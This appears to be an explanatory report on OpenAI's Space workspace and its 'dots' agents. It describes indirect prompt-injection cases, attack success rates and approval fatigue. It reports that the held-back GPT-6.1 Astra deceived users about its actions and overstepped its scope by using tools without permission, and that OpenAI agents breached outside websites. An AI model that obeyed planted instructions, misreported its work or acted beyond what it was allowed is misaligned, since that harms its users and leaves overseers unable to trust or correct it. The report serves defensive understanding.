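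Strangers can't open a page and type on it, but they could still manipulate a dot through text that teammates and plugins add. Nadia uploaded the supplier's delivery schedule as a PDF, Omar may paste in an email from an advertising agency, and the Meetings plugin writes notes on what outsiders say in calls. Once that text is on a page, it looks like the team's own work.

Space also makes planted instructions harder to recognise. A sentence telling an AI agent what to do is suspicious in an email from a stranger, but it may be normal on a page in Space, where coworkers are supposed to leave comments asking ChatGPT or a dot for changes. A dot has to work out who wrote a comment and whether that person may make the request. A request to change a heading is fine, but a request to email the budget to a new address is not, even if Omar really wrote the comment.

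A file containing malicious instructions is also more likely to manipulate at least one dot when many dots read it. If 30 dots read the file and each has an independent 2% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. But the dots probably share a model, so their chances aren't independent, and a text that fails or works with one may do the same with most of them.

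A team can reduce the risk by keeping outsiders' files in a separate space and telling dots to treat them only as information. Removing a sink is more reliable. If Claire's dot reads supplier files every day, she can block it from sending anything outside the company, so it can't email the accounts to an outsider even if a file contains a planted instruction to do so.

### Cases from other workplace assistants

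Researchers have found this kind of flaw in products from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. The best-known is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. A single email could make Copilot leak internal information to an outsider, even if the victim didn't click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said no customers had been affected.

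Two later cases are closer to Space because they involved shared documents. In August 2025 the security company Zenity showed that a single shared document could make ChatGPT leak secrets, such as access keys, from a user's connected Google Drive. OpenAI added protections after Zenity reported the problem. In December 2025 Noma Security disclosed a flaw that could let Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant, leak an employee's emails, calendar entries and documents. Google fixed it by changing how the assistant worked with one of its search systems.

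In all three cases, researchers reported the flaw and the company fixed it before publication. But the companies couldn't make the assistants immune to manipulation, and mostly closed the particular route through which information had leaked. ChatGPT now has a more general protection against such leaks, which OpenAI calls Safe Url. It looks for information from a conversation that is about to go to a third party, and either blocks it or shows it to the user and asks whether to send it. Dots may use the same protection or something similar.

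OpenAI also pays outsiders to find such flaws. Its safety bug bounty covers text that can reliably hijack another user's agent or make it leak data.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Published success rates for attacks range from under 1% to more than 90%, mostly because the tests differ in how hard the attacker tries. OpenAI reports that a 2025 email attack on ChatGPT worked 50% of the time in testing when the user asked for thorough research on the day's messages. That attack was carefully made and not typical. OpenAI says most of the attempts it knows of fail because ChatGPT refuses to comply.

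*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports the results of a large competition, with about 272,000 attempted attacks against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its answer to the user showed no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second condition makes the test especially relevant to dots, whose owners often see little besides the final result.

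Attackers don't have to stop after one attempt. The *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic's safety report on that model, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan that used only strong attacks:

| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 34% | 63% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 13% | 58% | 88% |

Anthropic had an interest in a result that favoured its own model, but even against that model, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded more often than not. If attempts against GPT-5.1 had been independent, at least one in a set of 10 would have succeeded about 74% of the time. The actual rate was 58%, which suggests that some attacks are consistently harder than others against the same model.

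Defences added around a model may be weaker than they look. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed specifically to beat each one. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of them had found attack success rates near zero. So a low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. A company testing its dots should let the testers see what failed and try again.

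GPT-6 Astra, the model dots ran on at launch, is newer than all the models in these tests and may resist attacks much better. But a dot reads untrusted text every day, and more of it than a chatbot does. If dots across a large company received 10,000 malicious messages a year and 0.1% succeeded, about 10 attacks would get past the model, though other checks might still stop them. OpenAI says its protections for the dot's browser "do not eliminate" the risk.

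### When people approve without reading

Approval requests leave a decision to the person who will face its consequences. They are also the only safeguard here that can use information the dot has never had. Mara stopped an invoice that no automatic check could have caught, because she remembered a discount from a phone call.

But an approval is only useful if the person reads the request. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that they approve carelessly, since 93% of the requests may have deserved approval. Research on warnings gives more reason to worry. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts about prescriptions, depending on the study.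 Doctors stopped paying attention partly because many of the alerts were irrelevant.

But people do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which are often false alarms, but users of both browsers clicked past no more than about a quarter of warnings about malware and fake websites. People seem able to keep taking a warning seriously if it is usually right.

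This suggests that a dot should rarely ask for approval. Suppose Nadia's dot asks 40 times a working day, and one request in 400 is a real mistake. She will see a mistake about every two weeks, among some 399 harmless requests. If she then lets the dot make routine edits without asking and requires approval only for outside emails and price changes, it will ask four times a day. If the mistakes that matter were all in those two groups, she would still see one about every two weeks, but among only 39 harmless requests.

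The drawback is that nobody checks the other 36 actions in advance, so they should be ones that the team can undo. OpenAI's design partly follows this rule. Read-only research needs no approval, a payment does, and a bank transfer requires the owner to take over. Approving a login once per session also saves clicks, but that one click covers many later actions that the owner hasn't seen.

The wording of a request also affects how carefully Ben checks it. He might quickly approve "Send the email?", but "Send *Staff launch deck* to two people outside the company?" includes the file name and the number of recipients, which he needs to check.

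### The model OpenAI held back

These checks are needed less often if the model itself behaves well. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back the day before DevDay, "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users about its actions. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model also did worse than GPT-6 Astra at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

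This is overreach, and it would be worse if the dot also misreported what it did. If a dot uploads Ben's slides to a public site and tells him, he can fix the mistake within minutes. If it tells him it sent them as an attachment, he may not find out until a competitor has them. Activity View would help only if it showed what the dot actually did, not just what it reported.

Jain said OpenAI has to find a line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into difficulty (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). A dot that gives up whenever an attachment is too large is nearly useless, but the persistence that makes it useful also leads it to the file-sharing site. Training a model to be more persistent can therefore make it overreach more, unless the training also teaches it when to stop and ask.

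The decision is evidence that OpenAI's tests can find such a problem before release, and that the company will sometimes act on what it finds, even just before its biggest event of the year. It also shows that a newer model can be worse in this respect than the one before it. Owners who loosen their Custom Rules after two good months are relying on how their dot's model behaved in that time, so if OpenAI changes the model, they should tighten the rules again for a while.

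OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. On 16 November it announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the results. The four organisations' findings could be more convincing than OpenAI's own tests, but they will cover its models and safeguards in general and may include little about dots.

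GPT-6 Astra's abilities pose a risk separate from its behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level. A dot working on a slide deck has no reason to use such skills, but they make a failure more serious, because an overreaching agent might break past a login page that would stop a less capable one.

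### Incidents so far

OpenAI's agents had caused harm outside the company before it launched dots. Kobie lists several cases that OpenAI had admitted by late September. Its agents had breached an Australian health care statistics site and US government websites, including that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. They had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Over the summer there had been an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

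None of these cases involved a dot, and the agents may have had more freedom than a dot gets. But the cases show that overreach by OpenAI's agents has affected people who never used them. A dot's safeguards mostly protect its owner. The owner can set Custom Rules and pause the dot, but a shop that receives an unwanted email from it or a website it visits cannot.

Dots have a short track record, and few people could use them for most of that time. Even two months without problems would be weak evidence about rare failures, and an owner might not notice a small one, such as an email that included a file it shouldn't have.

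## How well do Space and dots work, and how do they compare with other office software?

Early users found dots useful enough to keep using despite frequent faults, but disagreed about how polished Space was. Most of their accounts are based on a few days of use. Experiments with other AI tools show gains in speed and writing quality, but those tools didn't act in a team's shared files without being asked.

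### The first week

Shipper, who runs the technology publication Every, tested a dot named Boo for a few days before the launch. Boo sorted incoming Slack requests and emails so that Shipper could go through them without opening the inbox. While Shipper was rescheduling a flight, Boo warned that the new time clashed with a meeting request Shipper hadn't read.

But the same dot often dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and failed to connect to the browser in the ChatGPT app. Shipper and Boo also lost track of where a job was supposed to happen, since Boo could use its own computer, the app's browser or a separate ChatGPT thread. Shipper considered dots too buggy to recommend and suggested waiting a week or two, but had started going to the dot instead of opening a new Codex thread. That habit is better evidence in favor of dots than praise would be, although a reviewer has a professional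 reason to keep using a product.

Shipper liked Space better and called it an "easy drop-in replacement" for Proof, Shipper's previous document editor. But *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026), written for the Apple-focused site MacStories a few days after Voorhees attended DevDay, compares a page to a rudimentary Notion document and calls Space "a bit buggy", without describing the bugs.

The two reviewers also differ on permissions, but they may be talking about different things. Voorhees liked how gradually the dot, Puck, asked for access to new tools. Shipper's trouble may have come after that, with permissions that didn't work properly.

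Most of Voorhees's other complaints are about design. A dot can use only one of its owner's Macs at a time, and the owner has to grant access from that Mac. Voorhees works on one Mac and runs scripts on two others. When Voorhees was at a coffee shop and wanted Puck to fix a script, Voorhees had to connect remotely to the right Mac, authorise the dot there and switch back to the laptop, which bad Wi-Fi could make impossible.

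Because each person can have only one dot, all their jobs end up in one long conversation, which ChatGPT's search didn't cover at launch. Voorhees reports OpenAI's argument that GPT-6 Astra is good at everything, so nobody needs a specialised dot. But someone with five projects may still want five conversations to keep the work separate. Voorhees suspected that OpenAI was really worried about running out of servers, which fits what Sam Altman said about the limited release.

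Voorhees found two ways around the problem. When an idea grew into a project, Voorhees moved it to a Codex thread and left the dot to manage it. Written work could go into Space, where coworkers could help with it.

### What people reported in December

*ChatGPT Dots* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) describes a few days of using a dot in a business that Hoeijmakers runs with a partner. The partner was enthusiastic immediately, but Hoeijmakers had read OpenAI's email several times without seeing what was new, since ChatGPT could already use documents and calendars and automate recurring tasks.

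Hoeijmakers was won over by continuity. The business has many "open loops", such as an email that needs a reply or a proposal that needs a decision. None is difficult, but remembering them all is tiring. Hoeijmakers wanted a dot that would interrupt only when something mattered. However, the account gives no example of the dot catching a forgotten reply, so it is better evidence of what a small business might want from a dot than of what a dot achieves.

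TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* is more favourable. Its writer, Graham Barlow, connected a dot to a Google email account and calendar, and the dot spotted something Barlow had missed.

| Tester | When and how long | Setting | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipper | Late September; a few days | Technology publication | Sorting messages, warning of a clash, writing in Space | Dropped messages, permissions, browser connection |
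| Voorhees | Around 2 October; a few days | Apple-focused publication, several Macs | Gradual requests for access, managing projects | One dot, one Mac at a time, no search, bugs in Space |
| Barlow | 2 December; first impressions | Google email and calendar | Noticing something unasked | Little so far |
| Hoeijmakers | 5 December; a few days | Small business | Continuity between jobs | Context that would be hard to take elsewhere |

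A few days is too short to show whether a dot gets better as it learns its owner's habits, which is OpenAI's main promise, or whether the owner will still read its messages in March. These testers also mostly describe one person with one dot, so their accounts reveal little about how Space works when six coworkers and their dots share a page.

### What OpenAI has fixed since launch

OpenAI has been quicker to add missing features than to announce fixes. It added shared slides in October, and on 28 October it began letting Pro users in the US text their dots through iMessage or RCS, the newer standard for phone messages. OpenAI says only the owner can text the dot, and the dot may also text first when it has news. Another company, Linq, carries the messages, so owners who discuss confidential work by text rely on Linq's security as well as OpenAI's.

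The "Keep updated" feature for pages, missing at launch, also seems to have arrived. Caswell (2026) reported in *ChatGPT just got a massive upgrade* on 21 November that Plus subscribers were getting documents that update themselves. A team that already uses an automation to watch for changes should check whether the automation or the feature is editing the page before turning on the other.

| Problem at launch | Status |
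|---|---|
| No shared slides | Fixed on 16 October |
| No texting with a dot | Partly fixed on 28 October, in beta for Pro users in the US |
| Pages that don't update themselves | Apparently fixed by 21 November |
| Dropped messages, faulty permissions, failed browser connections | No fix in OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October |
| No search in a dot's conversation; one Mac at a time | No fix in OpenAI's release notes up to 30 October |
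| One dot per person | Still the rule for Business and Enterprise members; OpenAI plans to allow more |

Companies often fix bugs without mentioning them in release notes, so the problems Shipper described may be fixed. Hoeijmakers doesn't complain about them in December, but writes more about the idea of dots than about daily use. A buyer can easily check by giving a dot 20 small requests over a week and counting how many it drops.

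### Experiments on teams that use AI

In the best-known experiment on this subject, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spend a day developing product ideas. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI chatbot. Each pair had one researcher and one person from the commercial side. Experts then scored the proposals.

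| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| One person with AI | 0.37 standard deviations higher |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 standard deviations higher |

A standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from their average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations means the average proposal from one person with AI scores higher than about 64% of proposals from people who worked alone without it. People who worked alone with AI also took about 16% less time.

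On average, one person with a chatbot did at least as well as two people without one. For someone who already had AI, working with a colleague made little difference on average, though pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals in the top 10%. Without the chatbot, researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones, but both groups mixed the two when they used it.

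The experiment supports using ChatGPT to draft a page. Omar could get some of the financial thinking that Claire would have contributed, but not what only Claire knows, such as a cost she has agreed on the phone. The experiment is much weaker evidence about dots, because the chatbot answered when people asked it to, the ideas were new, and there was no finished document for the AI to damage.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) tested something closer to Space. The study paired 2,310 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank. Both partners could send messages and edit the same text and images in real time. The participants made 11,138 ads, some of which then ran as real advertisements and appeared about five million times.

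People with an AI partner produced 60% more per worker and wrote better text, while pairs of people made better images. The ads from both kinds of team performed about equally well with the public.

The 60% gain in ads per worker appears to count only the humans. If each member of a human pair made 10 ads, the pair made 20, while a person with an AI partner made 16. The AI was therefore cheaper than a second person but added less output. A company that pays two salaries would probably be happy to get 16 ads for one, but if it had a deadline and two free employees, it would get more ads by pairing them.

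People in the mixed teams also edited less text themselves and sent more messages about what the text and images should contain. In Space, too, some of the time saved on writing is likely to go into explaining what to write.

The AI in the experiment had one human partner, who was present the whole time and could see each change. Dots are unusual because they can work unattended on files that several people share. Nadia's dot, for example, may work at night on a timetable that Omar and Ben also rely on. Neither experiment measured how long a wrong change remains when nobody is watching, or what happens when several people give AI agents conflicting instructions. However, both used models far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so ChatGPT may now draft better than their results suggest.

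### What happens in real offices

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton, 2025) studied people doing their normal work rather than spending a day inventing products. It followed 7,137 office workers at 66 companies for six months and randomly assigned access to Microsoft 365 Copilot. In the second half of the study, workers who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week. The study found no change in the amount or mix of work people did.

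Some of those researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but random assignment and records of actual computer use make the result more convincing than a customer testimonial. The result also suggests why AI may help individuals sooner than teams. Ben can read his email faster without asking anyone, but he can't shorten a weekly meeting unless Nadia, Omar and Claire agree.

Supporters of Space could reply that Copilot was given to individuals, whereas Space gives the whole team the same page. If everyone can see an accurate timetable there, they may agree to drop the meeting. That is plausible, but it requires people to change their routines as well as their software.

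Two British government evaluations of Copilot from 2025 show that the results depend heavily on how they are measured. In one, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In the other, the Department for Business and Trade also observed some staff doing set tasks. People with Copilot were faster and better at summarising reports and writing emails. They made slides faster but less accurately, and were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. The department found no solid evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

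Those results came from tools used in late 2024, and today's models handle slides and spreadsheets much better. The gap between perceived and actual speed may have changed less. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards thought it had made them about 20% faster. Newer data that METR published in February 2026 suggested a real speedup, but its size was hard to measure because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI.

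For the same reason, a team that tries Space shouldn't rely on a survey. It could toss a coin before each routine document to decide whether to make it in Space or the old way, and record the hours until everyone approves it, including corrections. Twenty documents should be enough to detect a large difference, though not a small one.

### Space and its rivals

Other office products also let people and AI edit the same documents, with assistants such as Gemini and Copilot that can change the text. Keverenge writes that OpenAI sets Space apart by putting the AI inside the shared workspace, whereas Google's Gemini assists from the side, but this difference is easy to exaggerate. Most companies care more about where their files end up.

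| Product | Where files live | How the AI edits | Whose permissions it uses | Moving work out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Space | ChatGPT | Directly in pages and slides, on request or through a dot | Those of the person asking, or of the dot's owner | Easy for slides, less clear for pages |
| Google Workspace with Gemini | Google Drive | In Docs, Sheets and Slides | Those of the person asking | Downloads in Microsoft formats or PDF; Google Takeout exports whole accounts |
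| Microsoft 365 Copilot | OneDrive and SharePoint | In Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Copilot Pages | Those of the person asking | Most files are already in common formats |
| Notion | Notion | In pages and databases | The user's for a personal agent; custom agents have their own access | Markdown, HTML, PDF, and CSV for tables |
| Anthropic's Claude Cowork | Folders on the user's computer | By changing the files themselves | The folders and apps the user has allowed | The files never left the computer |

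Microsoft's closest equivalent to a page in Space is a Copilot Page, which starts in a chat with Copilot. Coworkers can edit the page, and Microsoft says they can do so without seeing the chat, as in Space. A Copilot Page can also become a Word document or a PowerPoint presentation. This may be enough for a company that already keeps its files with Microsoft.

Notion is the product most similar to Space in form, as Voorhees noticed. It offered shared pages, comments and databases years before OpenAI did. In September 2025 it added an agent that can create and change many pages in one job, and in 2026 it added custom agents that run on a schedule or in response to events. A team that has organised its work in Notion databases would have to rebuild them as something simpler in Space.

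Cowork, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026, instead lets the Claude model read, change and create ordinary files in a folder on the user's computer, once the user gives it access. Leaving is easy because the user keeps the folder. But an ordinary folder doesn't let teammates see each other's edits as they type, so a team would also need Google Drive, SharePoint or something similar.

All five can act with the access of the person they work for, so Space isn't the only product whose assistant could share information with people who aren't allowed to see it. A custom agent in Notion, like a specialist dot, has the access its creator sets up, which may be narrower than any employee's or wider than that of the people who read its work.

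Customers can also use ChatGPT without moving to Space. On 17 September, OpenAI made ChatGPT for Word available to Enterprise and Edu customers, who can use it to draft, summarise and revise documents from a sidebar in Word. Similarly, ChatGPT Work can edit Google files.

### Dots, Muse and Grok Bots

Shipper advised people who already relied on Meta's Muse or on Grok Bots, the agents from Elon Musk's AI company, not to switch unless they also used ChatGPT or Codex heavily. That seems right, because the makers of all three products promise much the same things, and a new dot would have to learn its owner's habits from the beginning.

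Voorhees wanted dots to have two features found in Grok Bots and Muse. Grok Bots let one person run several agents, which is useful for keeping work separate from private life or one client separate from another. Muse can join a private network through Tailscale, so its owner can reach several computers without authorising each one on the spot.

TechSpot reports that Meta had human contractors handle some of Muse's phone calls in an internal experiment, and ended it after employees raised privacy concerns. One contractor made a racist remark during a call. People who call a business through an AI agent don't expect a stranger to be listening, so any company that offers such calls should disclose whether a person or an AI is on the line.

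Websites can also block agents. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping there, arguing that the agent hadn't identified itself properly, and was working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. An agent is much less useful for buying office supplies if the largest shops block it. OpenAI has tried to avoid this in Britain by making agreements with companies including Tesco, John Lewis and OpenTable, according to TechRadar. These agreements make a dot more reliable with those companies, but may also steer it towards them instead of the cheapest seller.

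### The case for one workspace

Space most clearly saves work by removing the need for copying, but teams still have to copy when someone important is outside Space, such as a shop that wants a Word file or a freelancer on the free plan.

A shared workspace also keeps useful context together. ChatGPT can write a better launch plan when it has the supplier's schedule, the meeting notes and the team's comments. But much of the context isn't shared, because each person still has a separate memory and separate chats. Google and Microsoft often have more context because they already host a company's email and calendars, which Space has to reach through connected apps.

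A dot also edits faster in Space than through a browser, as Shipper found. The speed matters when a dot makes dozens of changes, but it matters less when a person has to check each one. Say an edit takes three minutes through a browser and 30 seconds in Space, and Claire needs 10 minutes to check it either way. The edit is six times as fast in Space, but the whole job falls only from 13 minutes to 10.5, a saving of 19%. Reducing the time spent checking is therefore a better goal for most teams, who could, for example, ask ChatGPT to list every figure it has changed.

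### The case against it

Shipper liked OpenAI's ambition but feared that adding so much at once would make ChatGPT lose its simplicity. A user who wants a report can ask ChatGPT in a chat, ask ChatGPT Work, tag a dot on a page or set up an automation, and each method keeps its work and history in a different place. Shipper and Boo got confused by this after only a few days, even though Shipper tests such products for a living.

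OpenAI could answer that a dot will eventually make these choices for its owner. Boo already started and managed ChatGPT threads when it worked properly. Voorhees would go further and replace Projects with dots, one for each project and a head dot to coordinate them. People would then have fewer places to look, but someone would have to check the work of more agents. Until dots can make these choices, a team can keep things simple by using only two or three features.

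Dependence on one supplier is harder to avoid. Hoeijmakers points out that changing ordinary software means moving documents and contacts, whereas much of a personal agent's value comes from what it has learned about its owner's relationships, habits and unfinished business. A company that leaves OpenAI could export its slides and copy its pages, but it would lose its Custom Rules, automations and comments, along with months of corrections that taught each dot its owner's preferences.

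OpenAI can also change or end a product that customers rely on. On 11 September it told Enterprise customers that it planned to retire custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that many had built for particular jobs. Affected workspaces could no longer create new ones from 26 October, and most were due to lose their existing ones on 11 December. OpenAI provided a way to convert custom GPTs into plugins and let some customers delay until February, but customers still had to find, convert and test each one.

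One reply is that every alternative creates some dependence and that moving has become easier. In 2026 Anthropic and Google introduced ways to import memories from another chatbot by having it write out the information it has stored about the user. This should carry over stated preferences, such as "keep reports under 200 words", better than habits that a dot has never put into words. Under European law, Jonas, in Berlin, has a right to a portable copy of personal data he has provided, but regulators' guidance excludes conclusions that a company has drawn from it.

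The best protection is to keep important knowledge in documents that people can read. Once a month, Nadia could ask her dot to write down its goals, standing instructions, jobs in progress and the exceptions she has taught it, then save the document outside ChatGPT. It would help her if she switched to Muse, and would help a colleague just as much if Nadia fell ill.

Most companies already have a place for their files, and Space adds another. If the bicycle light budget is both on the company's drive and in Space, Claire may correct one copy while ChatGPT reads the other. The team would no longer have to copy text between a chatbot and a document, but it would have to copy changes between the drive and Space.

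Moving everything into Space would solve this for a new team with few old files. An established company probably has spreadsheets, contracts and access rules that Space can't replace yet, so it could instead decide where each kind of document belongs. For example, Claire keeps the budget in Excel on the company's drive, the page in Space links to it, and ChatGPT takes the budget figures from that file. Anyone who finds an old copy of the budget in Space deletes it. Launch plans and notes belong in Space because several people need to edit them with AI.
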